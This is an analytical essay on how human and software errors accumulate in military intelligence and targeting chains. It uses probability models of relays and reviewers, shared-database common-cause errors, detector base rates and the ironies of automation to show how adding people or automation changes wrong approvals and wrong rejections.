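# Human and machine error in military decision chains: what changes with the number of people involved

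## Who decides what in intelligence and targeting

Armed forces decide what to watch and what to attack through decision chains, the sequences of people and systems that turn information into an intelligence finding or a strike. One person notices an object in a photograph or a name in an intercepted call, another works out what it means, other staff check the conclusion, and a commander decides whether to act on it. A chain can run for months through several headquarters or begin and end aboard one aircraft, and software now does part of the work.

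A military decision chain involves two kinds of work. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and interpretation of information without using force. It produces findings, such as that a compound is a barracks or that a truck carries a missile. Targeting means choosing, checking, approving and attacking a target. People make mistakes in both, and a common remedy is to have someone else check the work. That person may catch the mistake, pass it on or make a new one. Which of these happens depends a good deal on their job and the information they receive.

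The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is a manual for targeting by forces that combine several services. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) compares NATO's published doctrine with what she learned from targeting courses, war games and more than fifty practitioners. Both are better evidence of who holds which job than of how well people do it.

### A fixed site

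An attack on a walled compound that an army believes to be an enemy barracks is a case of deliberate targeting, because the staff know the compound exists and have time to schedule the attack.

An intelligence analyst first studies the enemy's forces as a system to work out which installations matter and how they depend on one another. According to Ekelhof, this can take many months and should start in peacetime. An imagery specialist studies pictures of the compound, and a certified analyst measures the exact coordinates of the point a bomb should hit. A target developer (a "targeteer" in military usage) collects the results in an electronic folder with operational and legal information, and proposes the compound as a target.

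Two checks follow. Vetting is a check of whether the intelligence is right, such as whether a compound really houses troops. Validation covers whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fight. A lawyer advises on the legal part.

Vetting is the check aimed most directly at factual mistakes, but the American manual makes it optional. The commander asks for it when a target carries a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against vetting every target, because that would overwhelm the intelligence agencies and leave too little attention for the riskiest targets. The agencies' answers don't bind the commander. Ekelhof is stricter, and treats vetting as necessary for every target before anyone nominates it.

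Other specialists choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. A working group reviews the target, and a board of advisers and representatives of the land, sea, air and special forces discusses it with the commander. The commander approves the target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance because there is too little intelligence.

The crew that drops the bomb may see almost nothing. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of an F-16 sent to strike a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim points, a recommended weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and the weather forecast. After that, the job is mainly navigation. The pilot flies within range for the satellite-guided bombs, the computer suggests when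 to release them, and the pilot presses the switch. Nobody expects the pilot to confirm the target by eye, gather intelligence about it or do the legal analysis. In clear weather, a pilot with a camera would see more.

### A moving vehicle

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck on a road near a missile depot. The truck is not on any target list and may be gone in twenty minutes. Dynamic targeting handles cases like this in six steps.

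In *find*, a sensor detects the truck and the staff judge whether it is a possible target, no target, or still unknown. In *fix*, they turn more sensors on it to confirm its identity and exact location, and estimate how long it will stay within reach. In *track*, they keep it in view. If the camera loses the truck under a bridge, they probably have to fix it again. In *target*, they check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law and any restrictions, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain a decision. *Engage* is the order and the attack, and the staff and crew keep checking the truck's identity throughout. *Assess* is a first judgement of what the weapon hit.

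A planned strike on a compound goes through the same steps, but they mostly confirm earlier decisions. How much confirmation is needed is disputed. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that positive identification during execution is always required only in dynamic targeting. On that reading, a crew may attack the compound based on an identification made weeks earlier, but must always identify the truck during the strike mission itself.

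How much the crew knows about the truck varies widely. Commanders may give a crew only the information it needs to attack effectively, and according to the ICRC post, pilots may not know what type of target they are striking. But an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can perform every step itself, with much shorter coordination, and its crew may then see more than anyone else in the chain.

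The table simplifies both cases. Its last column is partly inference from the documents that each person handles.

| Role | Main task | What the person usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Works out what a place or vehicle is for | Reports of several kinds, many of which other people have already interpreted |
| Imagery specialist | Identifies and locates things in pictures | The pictures themselves, though rarely the inside of a building |
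| Target developer | Builds the folder and proposes the target | Other people's findings and database entries |
| Lawyer | Advises on the law and the rules of engagement | The folder or a briefing, with the estimate of civilian harm |
| Commander | Approves, disapproves or suspends | A condensed briefing; in a fast case, perhaps live video |
| Weapon crew | Carries out the attack | Anything from bare coordinates to a live view |

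The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe find, fix, track and assess as depending heavily on ISR, and target and engage as depending heavily on decisions and force. The natural border between intelligence and targeting therefore lies between track and target, where the question changes from "what is it, and where?" to "may we attack it, and shall we?" If the staff only follow the truck and report its route, their work is only ISR. This border separates tasks more clearly than people, since by Ekelhof's estimate intelligence personnel arguably perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Most of what a commander approves is therefore intelligence work.

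### Two ways of being wrong

A wrong approval means accepting a target or finding that the chain should have rejected. A wrong rejection means that someone rejects or misses one that was correct.

In intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), an analyst makes a wrong approval by reporting an ordinary fuel lorry as a missile launcher, and a wrong rejection by dismissing a real launcher as a fuel lorry. In targeting, a commander makes a wrong approval by authorising a strike on a compound that the troops have left and civilians have moved into, and a wrong rejection by removing a barracks still in use from the target list because an adviser doubted a sound report. (These examples are invented.) Mistaking the lorry for a launcher harms nobody while the mistake stays in a report, but it becomes a targeting error once a commander relies on it.

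Commanders and analysts can also put off a decision by marking an object "unknown" or suspending a target. Delay does little harm with the compound, since it will still be there next week. With the truck, waiting may amount to rejecting the target, which is an error if the truck really was a launcher. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that for the most urgent targets, commanders weigh the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of not attacking, and may accept a higher risk than usual. An extra check is therefore more likely to cause a wrong rejection with the truck than with the compound, even if the same person does it equally well in both cases.

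### Relays, reviewers and people working in parallel

A relay is a person who passes on or interprets information that the next person depends on. The officer who summarizes a thick target folder in a short brief is a relay, and the target developer is mostly one too. Relays are necessary because no commander can read everything, and a good relay adds knowledge that the previous person lacked. But each relay can also leave out a doubt, for example by changing "probably a barracks" to "barracks", and adding a relay doesn't give anyone a new chance to stop the strike.

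Reviewers, such as the lawyer and the members of the targeting board, can stop or question a proposed target or finding. They can catch a wrong approval, but they can also talk a commander out of a good target. How well they review depends largely on what they examine. A lawyer who reads in the folder that a compound is a barracks can judge whether attacking it would be lawful, but cannot tell from the folder alone that the barracks closed last year.

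People can also work in parallel. If two analysts study the same raw pictures without knowing each other's answers, the commander gets two opinions, and a disagreement between them is a useful warning. Military staffs often work in parallel for another reason, to get through more targets. The American manual encourages commands to share target development among partner organisations as an efficient division of labour. If two analysts each take a different compound, they get through the list faster, but only one person examines each compound.

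Even a true second look loses much of its value if both people rely on the same record. According to the 2018 manual, American target lists, no-strike lists (the registers of protected places such as schools and hospitals) and the text of target folders are all stored in one national database, which replicates its contents between hundreds of nodes worldwide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staff to use it rather than local databases, with good reason, since a correction can reach everyone, but so can an outdated entry. That would be a common-cause error, a single fault that makes several reviewers fail together.

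Job titles are not enough to identify who reviews a decision. The F-16 pilot could in principle refuse to release the bomb, but in cloud, with no independent view of the compound, the pilot is closer to the last person passing the decision along than to a reviewer.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually describes the human role in terms of a "loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the standard definitions for weapons to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human *out* of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

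American policy draws the line slightly differently. The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates "out of the loop" with the Pentagon's category of weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A person may still have switched such a weapon on and chosen where to send it. Whether that person is in the loop depends on where one draws it, which is DiNapoli's main complaint. He gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but only on it if the loop means keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead.

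The terms fit decision support systems even less well. A decision support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Ekelhof mentions two fairly simple examples, the Capability Analysis Tool, which estimates how effective a weapon would be, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. More ambitious systems can help to pick out possible targets. Such software has no authority, but like a relay it can sit between the evidence and the person who acts on it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an example of the danger, in which a system pulls in weather data automatically, the user doesn't know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and someone makes a risky decision based on expired information.

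When software only proposes targets, the chain still has a human in the loop, because a person approves the strike. But the software may fall outside the main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading includes such software. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would write the human-judgement requirement into law, in sections that cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

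"Appropriate levels" does not specify a number of people, and such a number would be hard to interpret. "The number of humans in the loop" can mean the people who handle the information, the people who can veto the strike, or the people who reassess the evidence from scratch. The first group has no obvious boundary. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* objects to judging an autonomous weapon by its operator alone, since its designers and the planner who sent it into the area also shaped what it did.

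At least eight people handled the information about the compound: the imagery specialist, the analyst, the target developer, the weapons planner, the officer who wrote the brief, the lawyer, the commander and the pilot. The commander could veto the strike. Perhaps the pilot could too, since American doctrine requires forces to call off an attack if the target turns out not to be lawful, but the pilot was unlikely to discover that in that weather. If the commander never asked for vetting, quite possibly nobody went back to the original pictures after the imagery specialist had finished with them. The count could therefore be eight, two or none, depending on whether it includes everyone who handled the information, only those who could veto the strike, or only those who rechecked the pictures. A ninth person who tidied up the brief would change only the first count.

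## What probability models say about adding people

Simple probability models can estimate the difference a ninth person would make, as another relay or as another reviewer. Most of the inputs below are illustrative rather than measured, so the results are useful mainly for showing what changes as people join the chain.

### Longer chains of relays

Suppose each of n relays passes the information on correctly with probability 1 − e, where e is the chance of a mistake, and that one relay's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The message arrives intact only if every relay gets it right, which happens with probability (1 − e)^n. The chance of corruption is therefore

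1 − (1 − e)^n.

If each hand-off is 98 per cent accurate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent, over five hand-offs and 18.3 per cent over ten. When the error rate per hand-off is small, this chance is close to the error rate multiplied by the number of hand-offs, so halving the error rate helps about as much as halving the number of hand-offs.

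The formula slightly overstates the risk because it treats every mistake as permanent. If the message can only be "barracks" or "not a barracks", a second mistake can accidentally undo the first, but this only lowers the chance of a wrong answer after five hand-offs from 9.6 to 9.2 per cent. Deliberate correction matters more, as when a relay who knows the area acts as a reviewer by asking whether the barracks closed last year.

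The formula also leaves out the knowledge that a good relay, such as an imagery specialist, adds. The 9.6 per cent figure is therefore a much weaker argument against using a specialist than against using relays who add nothing, such as a headquarters that only rewords a summary.

### All must approve, or any one may

The standard model of reviewers comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), in which the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation's structure turns individual errors into errors of the whole. They compared two extremes. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that one unit rejects can still go to another.

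They had firms and bureaucracies in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to decisions about targets. A chain in which the target developer, the lawyer and the commander must all agree is a hierarchy. Three headquarters would form a polyarchy if any of them could strike on its own authority, so that a target refused by one could go to the next.

Let g be the probability that a reviewer approves a valid target, and b the probability that they approve a wrong one. A reviewer with some skill has a g larger than b. If n reviewers with the same g and b judge independently, the error rates are as follows.

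| Rule | Chance of a wrong approval | Chance of a wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| All n must approve (hierarchy) | b^n | 1 − g^n |
| Any one may approve (polyarchy) | 1 − (1 − b)^n | (1 − g)^n |

Adding people under either rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. In a hierarchy, everyone must approve a target, so the probability of approving a wrong one, b^n, falls quickly as n grows. The probability of approving a valid one, g^n, also falls, so wrong rejections rise. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so adding people makes wrong rejections less likely and wrong approvals more likely.

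In a 1985 version of the article, Sah and Stiglitz explain that the two rules give different results only when two reviewers disagree, in which case the hierarchy rejects and the polyarchy accepts. The better rule therefore depends on how many of these split cases are valid and how serious each kind of error is.

This is a reason to use different rules for ISR and for targeting, even with the same people. If an army is searching for missile launchers and a false alarm only means taking another look, any analyst should be able to raise the alarm. The same army may well want unanimity before it fires at what the analyst found.

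### A list of 1,000 targets

In this example, a list of 1,000 proposed targets contains 50 wrong ones. A reviewer rejects 80 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the valid ones, so b is 0.2 and g is 0.95. The fractions in the table are averages over many such lists.

| Arrangement | Wrong approvals (of 50 wrong targets) | Wrong rejections (of 950 valid targets) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 |
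| One reviewer | 10 | 47.5 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 2 | 92.6 |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.4 | 135.5 |
| Three reviewers, any one may approve | 24.4 | 0.1 |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 5.2 | 6.9 |

Under the unanimity rule, each added reviewer rejects more valid targets for every wrong one stopped. The first rejects about 1.2, the second 5.6, and the third about 27, and a fourth would reject about 127. The ratio rises because each new reviewer has fewer wrong targets left to catch, while the number of valid targets they could reject by mistake hardly falls.

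Whether the third reviewer is worth having depends on whether avoiding one wrong strike justifies giving up 27 valid targets. Probability theory can't settle that. Most people would probably say it does if the wrong target is a full school and the valid ones are depots that will still be there next month. The decision is harder if the valid targets are launchers about to fire.

The quality of the list matters as much as the number of reviewers. If 200 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, the third reviewer would reject only 5.6 valid targets for each wrong one stopped, the same ratio as the second reviewer on the better list. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) proves more generally that the best number of levels in a hierarchy falls when the proposals are better or when evaluation costs more. This fits the Joint Chiefs of Staff's advice to save vetting for the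 targets most likely to be mischaracterised.

Under majority rule, three voters make fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer does. With five voters, the figures fall to 2.9 wrong approvals and 1.1 wrong rejections. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz argue that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly as long as their decisions were better than random, and that only the cost prevents this.

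But the votes have to be independent, and the members of a targeting board discuss the target before the commander decides. In discussion, a member can share a fact that no one else knew, but the others can also talk a lone doubter out of a sound objection. The 1988 model includes neither effect, because each member reports only a yes or a no.

That restriction also excludes an option that real staffs have, which is to suspend a target and collect more information. With two reviewers, about 106 of the 1,000 targets get a split verdict (90 valid and 16 wrong), and the staff could suspend these instead of attacking or discarding them all. That would be easy for the compound but may be impossible for the truck.

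The rules also differ in workload and speed. Three committee members who each study every target do 3,000 reviews. A hierarchy does about 2,770, because a target that someone has refused goes no further. The reduction is small because most targets are valid and pass through all three levels. But the hierarchy is slower, since each level waits for the one below. If a review takes five minutes, three people working at once finish in five minutes, while three working in sequence take fifteen, which would use up most of the truck's twenty minutes.

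Sah and Stiglitz point out that requiring all three people to approve produces the same results as letting any one of them veto, provided that coordination takes no time or effort. But if the lawyer is away from the desk and doesn't respond, the approval rule holds up the strike, while the veto rule lets it go ahead.

### When reviewers share a mistake

All the figures in the table depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all three look up the targets in the same outdated record and miss the same 10 wrong targets. Three reviewers then pass as many wrong targets as one did. An analyst who assumed independence would have predicted 0.4, which is 1/25 of the actual number.

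This is a common-cause error, and it can make three reviewers worse for the army than one. If each of the three still mistakenly doubts valid targets independently of the others, the chain rejects 135.5 valid targets instead of 47.5 and stops no more wrong ones.

A mixture of shared and separate errors seems more realistic. Suppose 5 of the 50 wrong targets look valid to anyone who relies on the record, and each reviewer independently stops eight-ninths of the other 45. One reviewer still stops 40 of the 50. On average, two reviewers let 5.6 wrong targets through and three let 5.1 through, but adding more reviewers who rely on the same record can't reduce the number below 5. A fourth reviewer who ignored the record, worked from recent photographs and caught 80 per cent of all wrong targets would reduce the number from 5.1 to about 1.

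Nuclear engineers faced the same problem because a second person often checks a plant operator's work, and the two may share training, instructions and assumptions. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Sandia National Laboratories, 1983) is a manual for estimating how often people's errors disable safety equipment. Its formulas give the chance that the second person fails once the first has failed. N stands for the second person's error rate when nothing links it to the first person's. In the last column, both people have an error rate of 0.01.

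| Dependence | Chance that the second fails after the first has failed | That chance when N = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The formulas can be read as weighted averages. At moderate dependence, it is as if the second person automatically repeated the first one's mistake in one case out of seven and judged afresh in the other six. Better training can lower N, the chance of error when judging afresh, but even if N were zero, the second person would still repeat the mistake in one case out of seven.

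A dependent checker is still useful. At moderate dependence, the pair fails about 15 times as often as an independent pair would, but only about a seventh as often as one person alone. Even at high dependence, the checker roughly halves the failures.

According to Yang and Park, two reliability researchers in South Korea, the values 20, 7 and 2 had no documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have kept using them unchanged.

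*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) showed that the formulas also conflict with the laws of probability when the two people's overall error rates differ. Suppose one person errs in 10 per cent of cases and the other in 1 per cent. The second person can repeat at most a tenth of the first person's errors, yet "complete dependence" puts the figure at 100 per cent. The 0.01 example avoids this problem because both rates are the same.

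Herberger and Boring also object that the formulas don't allow for negative dependence, where one failure makes the next less likely. An operator who has just failed to start one pump may take more care with the next. A reviewer who learns that a colleague missed a hospital might check the next folder more carefully.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has since developed a model in which analysts trace how a first failure changes the conditions for the next action. This seems a better approach for targeting than picking one of five labels. Two reviewers who work in different buildings but open the same database entry may be less independent than two who share an office but study different photographs.

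### When more guards mean less security

So far, the worst effects of an extra reviewer have been wasted effort and missed valid targets. The political scientist Scott Sagan went further, arguing that extra people can defeat the purpose they were added for. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American authorities rushed more security forces to nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to support still more guards and patrols. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why this could backfire: common-cause error (which he calls common-mode error), shirking and overcompensation.

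In common-cause error, the added component introduces a fault that defeats the others. A clear example is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. If one guard in 1,000 does so, the chance of having at least one is about 1 per cent with ten guards and 9.5 per cent with a hundred. The formula is the same as for relays, because one bad member is enough to defeat the whole group. A targeting chain runs a similar risk when it gives another reviewer permission to edit the shared database, even if every reviewer is loyal.

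Shirking means trying less hard because you expect others to do the work. Laboratory studies have measured this effect as social loafing. But Sah and Stiglitz showed that some relaxation can be sensible. In their model, where reviewers choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy apply a lower standard than those in a polyarchy because they know somebody else also checks the project. The lower standard saves good projects that repeated strict screening would reject. Shirking does harm when people relax more than the extra checks justify.

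On the list of 1,000 targets, shirking would have to cut each reviewer's catch rate from 80 per cent to about 42 per cent before three independent reviewers passed as many wrong targets as one diligent reviewer. A fall to 60 per cent would leave 3.2 wrong approvals, more than the 0.4 the chain's designers expected but fewer than the 10 that one diligent reviewer would leave.

Overcompensation is taking greater risks because the safeguards feel strong. A commander who trusts the reviewers might let the staff nominate targets on thinner evidence. With two independent reviewers, the wrong targets on the list would have to rise from 50 to 250 to bring wrong approvals back to 10. With three, even a list entirely of wrong targets would produce only 8 wrong approvals.

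In the mixed case, however, a tenth of the wrong targets look valid to anyone using the shared record, so three reviewers pass about a tenth of all wrong targets. If the staff nominates 99 wrong targets instead of 50, wrong approvals return to 10. Overconfidence that would be harmless with independent reviewers can therefore cause real harm when reviewers share a source.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three hypotheses in a computer simulation of a simple security system, adding guards in steps. The results supported two of them, including common-cause error. This shows that Sagan's reasoning can be internally consistent when written as equations, but it isn't evidence of how real guards behave, because the equations determined what the simulated guards did.

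Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* is probably the fairest reply to Sagan. Bunn accepts the danger Sagan describes and adds further concerns, such as that expanding a guard force could weaken the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He cites interviews with guards as some evidence that such problems did occur at American plants after the regulator ordered tighter security. But he points out, and says Sagan acknowledges, that these arguments prove only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

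### Normal accidents and reliable crews

Sagan's warning belongs to an older dispute about whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that occasional disasters are unavoidable in systems whose parts affect one another in unforeseen ways and are also tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. His main case was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small fault and the operators' misunderstanding of the reactor's condition grew into a crisis. On this view, backups can add risk as well as reduce it, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

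High-reliability theory is the optimistic answer. Its supporters started by studying organisations that were safer than their work seemed to allow. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. The crews had a steep hierarchy on paper, but in daily work they were more flexible than the researchers had expected, and people constantly checked one another's actions. Even the most junior sailor on the deck could halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior.

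In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the deck crew works under a rule that lets any one person veto a landing. With dozens of people watching, that rule should produce many wrong rejections. These do little harm on a carrier because a pilot waved off needlessly can usually circle and try again. The rule suits the compound better than the truck for the same reason.

The carrier example may not apply widely. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. For targeting, the biggest difference may be feedback. A deck crew repeats the same operation many times a day and sees at once when a landing goes wrong. People who approve a strike on a closed barracks may not find out for weeks, if ever, that something went wrong, so they have much less chance to learn which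 of their checks work. The carrier study also can't separate the effect of having more people check from the effects of training, practice and a sailor's authority to stop the work.

### The missing measurements

None of these works measured how often targeting reviewers catch a wrong target, reject a valid one, or make the same mistake as another reviewer. The example's figures of 80 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 wrong targets are all assumptions. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that all reviewers are equally able. In practice, the lawyer may catch almost every legal problem but rarely notice outdated imagery.

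The overlap between reviewers' mistakes is the most important missing number for predicting what another reviewer would add, and it is hard to get from ordinary records. Suppose two people, each with an error rate of 0.01, check the same 1,000 cases. The handbook's formulas give the expected number of cases in which both fail as 0.1 if they are independent, 1.5 at moderate dependence and 5 at high dependence. A headquarters would need thousands of cases to distinguish independence from moderate dependence with any confidence. It would also have to know about the shared failures, which are the cases in which both people thought everything was fine.

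A better way is to plant known errors in a set of folders, have several people review the folders separately and count how often they miss the same errors. The organisers know the right answers, so they can also count wrong rejections. To find out how much of the overlap comes from the shared record, they could repeat the exercise with everyone using the same database, and again with some reviewers working only from fresh photographs.

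## How automation changes the errors that remain

Software now does some of the relaying and checking in military decision chains. The arithmetic for human error also applies to software, except that software doesn't get tired and a fault in it produces the same mistake in every case that triggers it.

### Fewer slips, more repeats

In the earlier example, five relays corrupted a message 9.6 per cent of the time. A program that copies the compound's coordinates from the imagery specialist's measurements into the target folder, and from there into the aircraft's computer, should almost never swap two digits, even late at night.

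People perform much worse when they are tired. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), collects psychological research on soldiers' mistakes. In one study, performance on a task that combined decisions with short-term memory fell by 25 per cent for each day without sleep. In another, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants. Even rested people have trouble with conflicting evidence. In experiments, misleading information about an aircraft influenced operators of the Patriot air-defence system more if it arrived early. A designer can write a program that gives each piece of evidence the same weight regardless of the order in which it arrives.

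People who relay information sometimes catch errors by accident. An officer who types in coordinates may notice that they fall in the middle of a town, and a copying program will miss that unless someone has written a check for it. Software can also remove uncertainty more thoroughly than a person does. If the database has a field for a building's use but none for confidence, "probably a barracks" becomes "barracks" in every folder.

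Reviewers are harder to replace with a program. On the list of 1,000 targets, three independent reviewers let through an average of 0.4 of the 50 wrong ones, so a single program would have to catch 99.2 per cent to do as well. If the three partly share an outdated record, as in the mixed example, they let through 5.1 on average, and the program needs to catch only about 90 per cent. An army therefore can't tell how good the program must be unless it knows how much its reviewers' mistakes overlap. Running a second copy of the program on the same data wouldn't help, since it would normally give the same answer.

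Two systems with the same average error rate can fail differently. Suppose people check 10,000 folders and err independently in 1 per cent of them. They will make about 100 errors, and almost always between 70 and 130. Suppose instead that a program has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that spoils every folder. The expected number of errors is again 100, but there is a 99 per cent chance of no errors and a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 folders are wrong. Real faults usually affect only some of the folders. For example, a rule that treats any record without a closing date as current would put every closed barracks whose date is missing back on the list.

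Once someone finds a repeated fault, it is easier to repair than the lapses of an analyst who read some folders while half asleep, because a search for missing dates turns up all the affected folders and no search can identify the ones the analyst misread. But the army may attack several closed barracks before anyone traces the first mistake to its cause.

### Where the new errors come from

Many detection programs learn from labelled examples, such as thousands of pictures marked "launcher" or "not a launcher". Engineers then test each program on other pictures and report how often it was right. Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS means autonomous weapon systems) that this rate describes the sample and may not hold in new circumstances, which keep arising in war. A detector trained on launchers in a desert may fail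 in snow, or flag a kind of farm machine that nobody included among the "not a launcher" pictures.

Old data causes errors even when conditions are familiar. A detector may correctly match a building to a database entry that lists it as a barracks, but the entry may be a year out of date.

Thresholds are another source of error. A detector typically gives each vehicle a score and raises an alert if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Lowering the threshold reduces wrong rejections but increases wrong approvals.

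All of these errors start with people, who labelled the pictures, chose which features the program would use, set the threshold and neglected the database. Bo gives the example of targeting systems that treat regular changes of phone number, combined with other signs, as an indication that someone is a combatant. An analyst who believed this would misjudge the people in a few files, but software applies the same rule to everyone in the data, including all those who change numbers for an innocent reason.

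### A hundred launchers among 100,000 vehicles

Suppose drones film 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It raises 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the 1,089 alerts are right.

Before any alert, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 999. The detector is 90 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle (0.90 divided by 0.01), so an alert raises the odds to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. An alert is strong evidence, but launchers are so rare that most alerts are wrong.

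A manufacturer could truthfully call this detector 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies 98,991 of the 100,000 vehicles correctly, but a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.9 per cent of them correctly.

The system is still very useful for searching. An analyst would need 833 hours to look at every vehicle for 30 seconds, but about 9 hours to look at only the alerts. At three minutes each, the alerts take 54 hours. If a truck will be gone in twenty minutes, one analyst at that pace can check six or seven alerts, which on average contain about half a launcher.

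The army can improve these figures, but with every method in the table it misses more launchers. The reviewers reject 80 per cent of false alerts and 5 per cent of true ones, as in the earlier example, and judge independently of one another.

| Arrangement | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share that are right | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 999 | 8% | 10 |
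| Stricter threshold (finds 70%, flags 0.1% of the rest) | 70 | 100 | 41% | 30 |
| Search only near the depots (5,000 vehicles, 50 launchers) | 45 | 50 | 48% | 55 |
| Detector, then one reviewer | 86 | 200 | 30% | 14 |
| Detector, then two reviewers who must agree | 81 | 40 | 67% | 19 |

Even with two good reviewers, a third of the approved targets are ordinary vehicles. The reviewers did better on the list of 1,000 targets because 95 per cent of those were valid before anyone checked them. The two reviewer rows are optimistic, because a reviewer who looks for only 30 seconds at the picture that misled the detector may well make the same mistake.

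People also tend to forget how rare the thing they are looking for is. Heller cites a RAND Corporation scenario in which a commander hunting three officials learns that they are in a white Jeep with a black roof. Most cars in the area look like that, but he never asks how many do, so he orders a strike on such a Jeep and kills civilians.

The rarity of missile attacks is also a practical problem. The Army had set up its Patriot batteries for heavy missile attack, but according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, they faced nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, a period with 41,000 aircraft sorties.

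### The person left to supervise

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising an automated system can be harder than doing the work by hand. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

Designers who see operators as unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The designers' own mistakes can then become a major cause of trouble. The operators keep the tasks that designers couldn't automate, mostly watching for failures and taking over when one happens.

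Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. After long periods of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also starts without a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel.

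Citing experiments published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" when engineers installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, since the operator then has no sound basis for overruling it.

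If a detector handled the clear pictures and passed on only the blurred ones, imagery analysts could lose practice they need, because they presumably learn to read blurred pictures partly by reading many clear ones. Analysts who trained before the detector arrived might do well for years, but their successors might do worse. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) raised the same concern about operators of automated plants.

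Bainbridge suggested letting operators work by hand for part of each shift, or at least practise on a simulator. She wanted the failures of automatic systems to be obvious. If operators had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought it should use methods and a pace they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. She advised against faking computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. An army that plants errors in target folders to test its reviewers should therefore tell them afterwards which errors were planted. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

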